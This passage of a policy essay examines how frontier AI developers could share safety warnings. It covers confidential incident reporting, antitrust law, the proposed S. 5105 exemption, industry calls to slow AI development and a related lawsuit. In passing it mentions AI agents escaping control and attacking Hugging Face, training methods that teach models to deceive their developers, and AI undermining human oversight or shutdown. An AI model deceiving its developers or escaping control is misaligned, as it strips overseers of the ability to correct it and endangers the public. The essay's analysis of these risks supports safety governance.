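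An AI version of aviation's reporting system would need a recipient that neither competes with developers nor punishes them. AISI and CAISI could fill this role because neither is a regulator, but a law would have to stop other authorities from demanding the reports. The law would also have to offer broader protection than aviation's system does, because the FAA's promise doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and AI developers worry about customers, investors and state attorneys general. California's exemption of incident reports from public records requests protects companies much less than such a law would.

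The protection should probably have the same limits as in aviation. An agent's escape that harmed nobody would qualify, but the Hugging Face break-in would not, because it affected another organization. Intentional violations would not qualify either. A company would then have a good reason to report a harmless escape before the same weakness led to an attack.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, for the same reason as in the Forum's channel. Accepting reports from individual engineers would help, if their employment contracts allowed it. The recipient would also need to keep reports containing working jailbreaks out of any public database.

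Confidential reporting makes it less risky to speak up, but it can't reveal what a company chooses to hide. To find hidden problems, the American nuclear industry has an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also spreads good practices between plants. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally consider it more successful than a similar program in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with such access at several developers could notice when one company had found a flaw that the others still had. But their contracts would have to let them ask why that company hadn't warned anyone.

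## What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

Antitrust law is another reason developers give for telling rivals so little. It is meant to stop competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

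### The two tests

A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model because it expects its rivals to do the same has not broken this law. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing. Courts can infer one from emails, meetings, and behavior that would make no sense for a company acting independently.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors without considering why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or limit how much each company produces. Two bakeries that agree on a price for bread break the law even if the price is fair. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years.

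Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Defendants win most of these cases, but a case can last for years.

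### Exchanging information

Courts distinguish between sharing information and agreeing on what to do. Suppose two airlines email each other their fares for next month. If the emails help prove a secret agreement to fix fares, the per se rule applies. Without such an agreement, a court examines the exchange itself under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court recognized that even an exchange of prices can sometimes make a market more competitive.

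In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court found an exchange of information more suspicious if the information is current or about the future, if it is specific, if the companies keep it from the public, or if the market has few competitors. Frontier AI developers have few competitors and usually keep safety information secret, and both facts increase their antitrust risk. The main factor in their favor is that a technical description of a flaw usually reveals little about prices or product plans.

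### The limits of a safety defense

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on safety and competition is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

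The Supreme Court held that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Under the rule of reason, a court considers only how an agreement affects competition, and leaves Congress to decide whether an industry should have less competition.

This doesn't make cooperation on safety illegal. If cable manufacturers develop a better fire test together, customers get better cables, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. If they agree to sell fewer cables because cables cause fires, they are arguing, as the engineers did, that competition itself is unsafe, and courts don't accept that defense.

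Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers whether a court might treat frontier AI as an exception because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. He thinks this argument may have merit but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to rely on it. An antitrust expert surveyed anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) went further, suggesting that the 1978 ruling arguably prevents enforcers from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

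### Five exchanges in order of risk

According to Felstead, most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, and joint testing and shared incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns. His analysis helps rank the following hypothetical exchanges between two rival developers, A and B.

| Exchange | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sends B a jailbreak and a way to block it | Rule of reason | Very low |
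| A sends B a list of accounts it has banned | Rule of reason | Low |
| A gives B the results of danger tests on an unreleased model | Rule of reason | Moderate |
| A and B agree not to serve a certain customer | Either | High |
| A and B agree to delay their next models | Probably per se | Very high |

The jailbreak is the easiest case because it concerns a technical flaw and B decides for itself whether to use the fix. Customers of both companies get a safer product and lose nothing. The companies could still commit a serious violation by adding a commercial term. In Felstead's example, two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, which would be price fixing even if the money paid for safety research.

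A list of banned accounts is riskier to share because it contains information about A's customers. An honest business on the list could lose access to several models and would have a motive to sue. In 1925, however, the Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to share information about orders from building contractors who were cheating them. The contractors ordered cement for the same job from several manufacturers, then kept the extra if prices rose. The Court allowed the exchange because each manufacturer remained free to decide how to respond. A should therefore send only evidence of misuse, leave out what the customers paid, and let B investigate for itself.

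Test results on an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans. If company A tells company B that its next model can find unknown software flaws, B learns that the model exists, roughly how capable it is, and perhaps that it will launch soon. B might then postpone its own model or change its prices. Felstead warns against sharing projected release dates, and notes that access to a rival's unreleased model could also let a company infer sensitive commercial information.

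A can reduce this risk by sending the results to a go-between that passes on only a description of the danger and the test method. A could also share the results only with B's security staff, provided those staff play no part in product decisions. Neither precaution works perfectly in such a small industry.

When competitors jointly refuse to serve a customer, they are agreeing on conduct, not just exchanging information. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The manufacturers argued that the copying was unlawful, but the Court held that this didn't justify a boycott. The case closely resembles a joint refusal to serve resellers suspected of distillation, and helps explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious about countermeasures.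 Since 1985, courts have applied the per se rule to fewer boycotts, so A and B might get a chance to defend their agreement. They would be much safer if each reviewed the evidence and made its own decision.

An agreed delay carries the most risk because it restricts output. Customers have to wait for the new models, and neither company needs to worry that the other will launch first. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, although it made an exception for sports leagues, which can't exist unless competitors agree on rules.

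Felstead compares four designs for a pause, which he takes from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, the antitrust risk is low. A contract to pause could fall under the per se rule. Instead, the companies might all hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever it reports a dangerous model, whoever built it. This gives them a better argument for the rule of reason, especially if the tests are objective, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products. If a law requires the pause, the companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

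It is hard to design a pause that avoids the legal risk. Felstead points out that a pause works better if the companies promise to take part, check on each other and punish anyone who breaks the deal, but each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### Why uncertainty deters lawful sharing

A developer may avoid an exchange that its lawyers think is probably legal, because losing an antitrust case is so expensive. Winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses, so if customers lost $300 million, the companies would owe $900 million. A 1% chance of that award has an expected cost of $9 million, more than half of the $15 million that company A stood to gain from warning a rival in the earlier example.

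The federal government can't remove the antitrust risk by promising not to sue. Private customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and a later administration may decide to sue. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, using the companies' public statements as their main evidence.

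### The missing guidelines

In April 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which companies could consult for more than two decades to see how the agencies would analyze joint projects. The agencies promised more lenient treatment for some restrictions that might otherwise be illegal per se, if companies reasonably needed them to make a productive joint project work.

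The guidelines included "safety zones", where the agencies would normally presume that a project was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers. He may be too pessimistic about the research zone, since Google, Meta and xAI might have counted as three other efforts if only OpenAI and Anthropic had worked together. But neither zone would have protected an agreement to delay models.

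The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the document relied on outdated policies and didn't reflect later developments in the law. They offered no replacement and encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, was a commissioner at the time and voted against the withdrawal.

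On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. In the FTC announcement, Ferguson said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked about algorithmic pricing, data sharing and cooperation on labor in the announcement, but didn't mention AI safety. Several public comments did, according to Felstead. The comment period ended on April 24, and the agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They don't seem to have published a draft or final version by early December.

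A company can reduce its risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department can approve the plan, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. A review can take months, and the department can change its mind afterwards. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests about AI safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

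The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects companies against private plaintiffs as well as the government. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies of their project, plaintiffs who sue over it can generally recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover jointly designed safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks. The Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products or divide up a market, so it wouldn't protect a joint boycott or an agreed delay.

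### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies that wanted to share warnings about hackers once had similar antitrust concerns. In 2000, the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to help energy companies exchange information about cyberattacks and weaknesses. The department saw no threat to competition as long as participants kept to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

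The department and the FTC turned this into general advice in an April 2014 policy statement. They said that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They would judge exchanges under the rule of reason, and they considered properly designed ones unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An attacker's network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file is technical information, from which a competitor can learn very little about a company's prices or plans.

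This statement clarified the agencies' views but couldn't stop private lawsuits. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

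The Act protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing if they follow its rules, such as removing personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. A company that gives indicators to the federal government keeps any legal privilege and trade secret rights in them, and regulators generally can't use the indicators to take action against the company's lawful activities. But customers can still sue a company for careless security. The Act doesn't require anyone to share.

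To prevent abuse, the Act doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive plans. Company A would therefore have to be careful with its list of banned accounts and even more careful with test results on an unreleased model. The Act wouldn't protect the joint refusal or the agreed delay.

The larger problem for AI developers is that Congress wrote the Act to protect computer systems and the data on them. It easily covers warnings about an attempt to steal a model's weights, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is harder to fit under it, because the jailbreak endangers the public without harming the developer's computers. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which describes many jailbreaks. A discovery that some training method teaches models to deceive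 their developers probably falls outside the Act too. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in reading the Act to cover safety research shared between developers, but considers explicit protection more prudent.

Even the protection for cyber threats has become unreliable. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. Congress then extended it for a few months at a time, and the last known extension ran until September 30, 2026. It is unclear whether the Act is in force in December 2026. A developer's lawyers would have to check before relying on it, and plan for another lapse.

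### The European rules

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements and coordinated behavior that restrict competition. It exempts cooperation that promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Fines for violations can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

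In Europe, warning competitors about a jailbreak should cause little legal difficulty, but sharing information about future plans is legally dangerous. A single disclosure by one company can break the law if a rival receives it without objecting and takes it into account. An EU exemption covers joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, a limit the largest developers might exceed.

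European courts have been somewhat more open to public-interest arguments. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court let the Dutch bar restrict partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the restriction protected the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court made clear that this reasoning can't justify an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition, so an agreed delay would still be risky. European officials may not be sympathetic either. Law360 summarized the view of the EU's top enforcer in the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

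### A real barrier or a convenient excuse?

Developers raised the issue well before the disputes of 2026. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which forms of safety coordination antitrust law permits. The Forum's year of talks before its sharing agreement also suggests the legal concern was real. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though commercial secrecy could explain it just as well.

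Skeptics of an antitrust exemption can point out that developers already exchange jailbreaks and compare evidence of distillation, and have tested each other's models, without any new protection. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, according to a summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes furthest, calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

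Antitrust law also can't explain much of the silence described so far. A company doesn't restrain trade by reporting an escaped agent to a government institute, letting a parliamentary committee read a redacted report in confidence, or publishing how many warnings it has shared. Competition and liability explain these omissions better.

Removing the antitrust risk might not change a company's decision about warning a rival. In the earlier example, a warning left its sender $35 million worse off. If antitrust risk accounted for $20 million of the cost, an exemption that removed all of that risk would still leave the sender with a loss of $15 million.

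The claim that antitrust is the main barrier to cooperation on safety is therefore too broad. It is convincing for joint refusals and agreed delays, and plausible for test results on unreleased models. But antitrust is a poor reason to keep a jailbreak or an accident secret, because the legal risk is small and companies already share similar information about cyberattacks.

Developers could test the claim that antitrust law is holding them back by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. None had done so by 2025, according to Felstead, perhaps because they feared that the department would decline to answer and leave them more exposed. But a senior US official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, Law360 reported. A good first request would be to share safety-test results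 through a go-between, without names or release dates. If the department objected to even that, developers would have much stronger evidence for the claim.

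## Should AI safety cooperation be exempt from antitrust law?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption wide enough to let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is far more than a business review letter could give them. The debate often confuses this request with a more modest one, for permission to warn each other about dangers. A company that agrees to a slowdown gives up the freedom to release its model whenever it likes, which it would keep if it only received a warning.

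### What the bill would protect

The main proposal in Congress covers both warnings and slowdowns. It is S. 5105, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, alongside a House version from one member of each party. The exemption would apply to six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization that one of them controls, steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
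2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
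6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

This list would cover important findings that don't fit well under the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, such as a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon or a training method that teaches models to deceive their developers. It would leave out sycophancy, fraud and most other everyday harms. Developers could still share information about those, but only under ordinary antitrust law.

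The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI.

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Agreeing to a delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in writing beforehand |
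| Purpose | Only to address a covered risk | Only to reduce a covered risk |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |
| Explicit exclusion of price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts | Yes | No |

Despite the word "only", an "insubstantial part" of what the companies do may serve another purpose. A company that receives information must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

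If someone sues, the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. If they fail, the attorney general can ask a court to stop them. A court can also stop them if the attorney general shows that their conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall, even if their motives were good.

The bill's oddest feature, shown in the last row of the table, is that the clause ruling out price fixing and boycotts applies only to exchanges of information, although an agreement to limit products is much more likely to harm customers. Suppose companies A and B agree not to serve a reseller they suspect of distillation. The bill would not protect this as an exchange of information, because it is a boycott. But A and B could call it an agreement to limit the "use" of AI and notify the department, and the exclusion of boycotts would no longer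 apply.

The omission may have an innocent reason. If two developers release their models only to trusted partners at first, they are jointly refusing to serve everyone else, and a ban on boycotts might prohibit that. But this doesn't explain why the bill doesn't prohibit price fixing in agreed delays. Congress could add that prohibition without weakening any real safety measure.

### Two cases under the bill

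Suppose A discovers in testing that its unreleased model can find unknown software flaws and use them to break into networks, and it sends B its results and test method. The bill would probably protect this exchange, because the danger is an offensive cyber weapon and A wants B to check its own model. A wouldn't have to notify anyone. It should leave its launch date and prices out of what it sends, because they serve no security purpose.

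B would have to keep the results away from staff who plan its products. If its managers used the results to launch a product sooner, B would lose its protection, but A seemingly would keep its own, because that condition applies only to the recipient.

Now suppose B finds the same ability in its own model, and the companies agree to hold back both models for 60 days while software makers fix the flaws. They send the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the length of the delay. The delay can start immediately, since the bill sets no waiting period and doesn't require the department's approval. The department can't release the notice to the public, so customers might never learn why the models were delayed.

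If customers did find out and sue, the case would depend on why the companies had agreed. Perhaps B's model was behind schedule anyway, and one of B's managers wrote that the deal would stop A from taking B's customers. A court could decide that keeping those customers was a substantial part of the agreement's purpose. B would then lose the exemption and could owe three times the customers' losses.

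The bill is weaker on the length of a delay, because it does not explicitly require companies to choose the shortest or least restrictive delay that would work. If 60 days were enough and A and B agreed on a year, a court might treat the extra time as evidence of a commercial motive. But if the companies were sincere and just too cautious, the attorney general could stop the delay only by showing that it increased the danger, not by showing that it hurt customers too much.

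Almost any advanced model could now qualify, because the definition of a covered risk requires only the "potential" for harm. Leading models can already break into well-defended simulated networks, so developers could usually point to a real cyber risk when they agreed to a delay.

The purpose test also creates a problem for cooperation against distillation, one of the bill's main aims. Developers want to protect their revenue as well as national security. A reseller that lost its accounts would argue that protecting revenue was more than an insubstantial part of the reason for closing them.

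### The attempt to use the defense bill

Ten days before introducing S. 5105, Schiff and Banks tried to attach a similar exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record of July 13, 2026 contains their amendment, number 6561, marked "ordered to lie on the table", which means that the Senate had not rejected it and could consider it later.

The amendment covered delays more narrowly than S. 5105 does. It protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas S. 5105 explicitly protects the agreement to delay. A company relying on the amendment could have argued that its talks were exempt and still faced a lawsuit over the resulting agreement.

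In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but it apparently did not survive the negotiations. Neither the amendment nor S. 5105 seems to have become law by early December, and there is no public sign of a vote on S. 5105.

### The call to slow down

The exemption attracted much more attention in September, when the heads of the leading companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together. Felstead had already noted in June that Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*,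 Associated Press). They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

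Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to take unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training, and said progress would "still seem fast".

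The second step raises the antitrust questions. Huamani reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But no US agency can protect companies from private lawsuits just by giving permission. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A reliable waiver would have to come from Congress or from a process Congress had authorized.

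Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably. Stan reports that two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The most concrete result so far is the three companies' planned safety standards body, which had not opened by early December. Its legal risk will depend on what members promise. An antitrust challenge would be difficult if the body publishes a test and lets each company decide how to use it. A promise not to release any model that fails would be riskier, because it is an agreement to limit output.

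A 2004 law gives standards organizations some of the protection that joint research projects have, but it may not help AI safety cooperation much. The organization must use open procedures that balance the interests of the people affected, and a body run by three competitors might not qualify. The law also protects only the organization, not the companies that take part.

### A lawsuit over public statements

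On September 18, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide.

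The subscribers argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Each person's loss might be small, but if ten million subscribers each lost $5, to take invented figures, the companies could owe $150 million after tripling.

The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

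That evidence looks thin, because executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and Amodei said his second step still required coordination across the industry. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were working together privately. But if they were discussing test methods and not how fast to develop models, that work would support a much weaker claim. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

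The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani reports that they don't object if a company slows down by itself or asks Congress for an exemption. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The suit may already discourage companies from disclosing their safety talks, since announcing them gives plaintiffs evidence and staying quiet may avoid a lawsuit. The public would be better off if companies published the terms of such talks, and an exemption could require that. S. 5105 instead makes notices of agreed delays confidential.

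### Is existing law enough?

Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal at the Law Reform Institute, make the fullest case for the bill in a Just Security article. They first argue that fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. An engineer who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to contact the other companies quickly, but a company lawyer may need weeks to study the facts. The joint research law is designed for formal agreements, and business review letters are too slow.

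Schnabel and Crane support this with companies' requests for government action and employees' off-the-record remarks. They also quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees.

Several antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation. One admitted that fear of legal risk might discourage some useful conduct, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested a standards organization instead. The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began without an exemption, which supports this view.

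Those talks do not show that the law is clear enough for everyone. Three rich companies can pay for legal advice and absorb the cost of a lawsuit, while a startup may decide that sharing a warning isn't worth the trouble. Still, Schnabel and Crane's evidence comes mostly from people with a reason to blame the law, and a company that doesn't want to help a rival can say that its lawyers refused. Their argument is more convincing about quick, informal contact between engineers than about the industry's silence in general.

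### Guidance or legislation

The Justice Department and the FTC might be able to solve the problem by publishing guidance. Schnabel and Crane consider this a good first step. So do groups with very different politics, including the research organization RAND and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, both of which asked for guidance. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has begun work on new guidelines, and in April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

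But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, so Schnabel and Crane want a statute modeled on the 2015 law on cyber threats. They concede that the earlier law may not have changed much about what was legal, but argue that it was valuable because it made the rules clear.

Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance anyway. One argued that technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, or that short-term politics might shape them, while agencies can easily amend or withdraw their guidance. That flexibility can also hurt companies, as it did when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines. Another expert supported business review letters but lacked confidence in today's agencies. Only one of the experts quoted seemed willing to accept a formal exemption.

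The Chamber asked the experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are limited evidence of their views on information sharing. An expert who opposes an antitrust exemption for such agreements might accept one for sharing jailbreak warnings.

S. 5105 might also provide less certainty than its supporters hope. Unlike the 2015 law, it requires companies to prove that they had almost no purpose besides security, and a court might need to read their emails and question their staff to decide. A company could win only after years of the litigation its lawyers wanted to avoid. For exchanges of purely technical information, Congress could simplify the defense by protecting specific material, such as a jailbreak, a test method or a fix.

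Even a simpler rule would remove only antitrust risk. Unlike the 2015 law, S. 5105 does not address privilege, trade secrets or other liability, so a warning could still be used as evidence in a negligence case.

### Safety as a cover for cartels

Schnabel and Crane think the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. An earlier exemption supports critics who doubt this. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write their own codes of fair competition and exempted them from antitrust law. Many industries used the codes to raise prices or limit production, until the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935.

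Companies have also used safety arguments against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and packed a fire safety association's meeting to keep it out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the largest of these companies from antitrust liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). One of the Chamber's experts, perhaps with such cases in mind, warned of industry groups that set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

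The Trump administration's charge of "moat-digging" is similar. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Large AI companies could agree on safety tests that small ones can't afford, or slow down together so that nobody overtakes the leader. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. Amodei may be sincere, but a rule that depends on sincerity is hard to enforce.

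Schnabel and Crane can reply that S. 5105 would protect startups too and would make the companies prove their motives. This requirement is a better safeguard than Congress provided in 1933. It works well against a price hidden in a jailbreak warning, because the price has no security purpose. It works less well against an agreed delay, because the delay both reduces risk and protects profits, and the companies themselves may not know which reason mattered more.

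People can oppose an exemption and still want companies to talk. Hanley and Rao dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The administration objects to a broad exemption for a slowdown, and that objection doesn't conflict with its promise to help companies coordinate against distillation.

### Who should set the pace

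Schnabel and Crane have a good reason for including delays in the bill. Suppose three American companies have developed similar hacking models, and two release them only to trusted partners. If the third releases its model to everyone, Chinese developers can distill that one, and the other two have lost customers without preventing this. The same problem arises if several companies want to give the government more than 30 days to test their models, because none wants to be the only one that waits.

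This shows that the companies need a common rule, but not that they should write it themselves. The government could require 60 days of testing for every developer, including companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. One of the Chamber's experts wanted the government to set rules for frontier models in advance, because major developers had "already proven" that their incentives would not keep people safe. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

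Amodei has moved toward this position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and a broader effort to pace development. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

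The practical objection to government rules is that they may never be adopted. Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation, and in late September he settled for a voluntary accord. If Congress doesn't act, private agreements may be the only way to slow AI development. But an antitrust exemption would also have to pass Congress, which may be no easier. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" from antitrust law so they could collaborate.

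### Separating warnings from slowdowns

Warning a competitor can be hard to separate from agreeing with it to slow down. If developer A tells developer B about a dangerous ability and each then decides to delay its model, they have shared information and acted independently. If A adds that it will wait as long as B does, it has offered a deal. A careful warning should therefore describe the danger, the evidence and a possible fix, but not what the sender plans to do with its own model.

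Congress could reflect this difference by splitting S. 5105 in two. The case for protecting warnings is good because customers lose almost nothing when a developer learns about a flaw, the legal risk is already low, and a clear rule would mainly help small companies and engineers who need to act quickly. The danger would probably be modest, and so would the benefit, since competition and liability would still discourage many warnings.

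When competitors agree to a delay, they need more supervision than a confidential notice provides. Congress could use the Defense Production Act as a model. The Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors to meet national defense needs, and it gives participants an antitrust defense. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose and publish that finding. The agreements expire. The government used this process during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

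A similar process for AI could approve an agreement to delay releases for 60 days while software makers fix flaws that a new model can exploit. The government would know which models the agreement covered and could end it once the fixes were ready. An open-ended limit on the pace of AI progress should instead require a law, because it would affect many people who have no part in the agreement.

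## Does knowledge of AI risk stay inside separate organizations?

Proposals to protect warnings between developers assume that knowledge of AI risk is stovepiped. That claim depends on four premises:

1. Different organizations hold different pieces of evidence about AI risk.
2. Nobody is in a position to combine them.
3. Combined, they would show something important that no single piece shows.
4. Someone who saw the combined evidence would act on it.

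The first premise is almost certainly true, since no developer can see inside a rival's training runs. But combining information that companies hold separately doesn't always improve safety. Combining their payroll records wouldn't, for example, so the case for sharing also depends on the other three premises.

### The comparison with September 11

The best-known example of stovepiping is the failure of US agencies to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described several clues that different offices had held.

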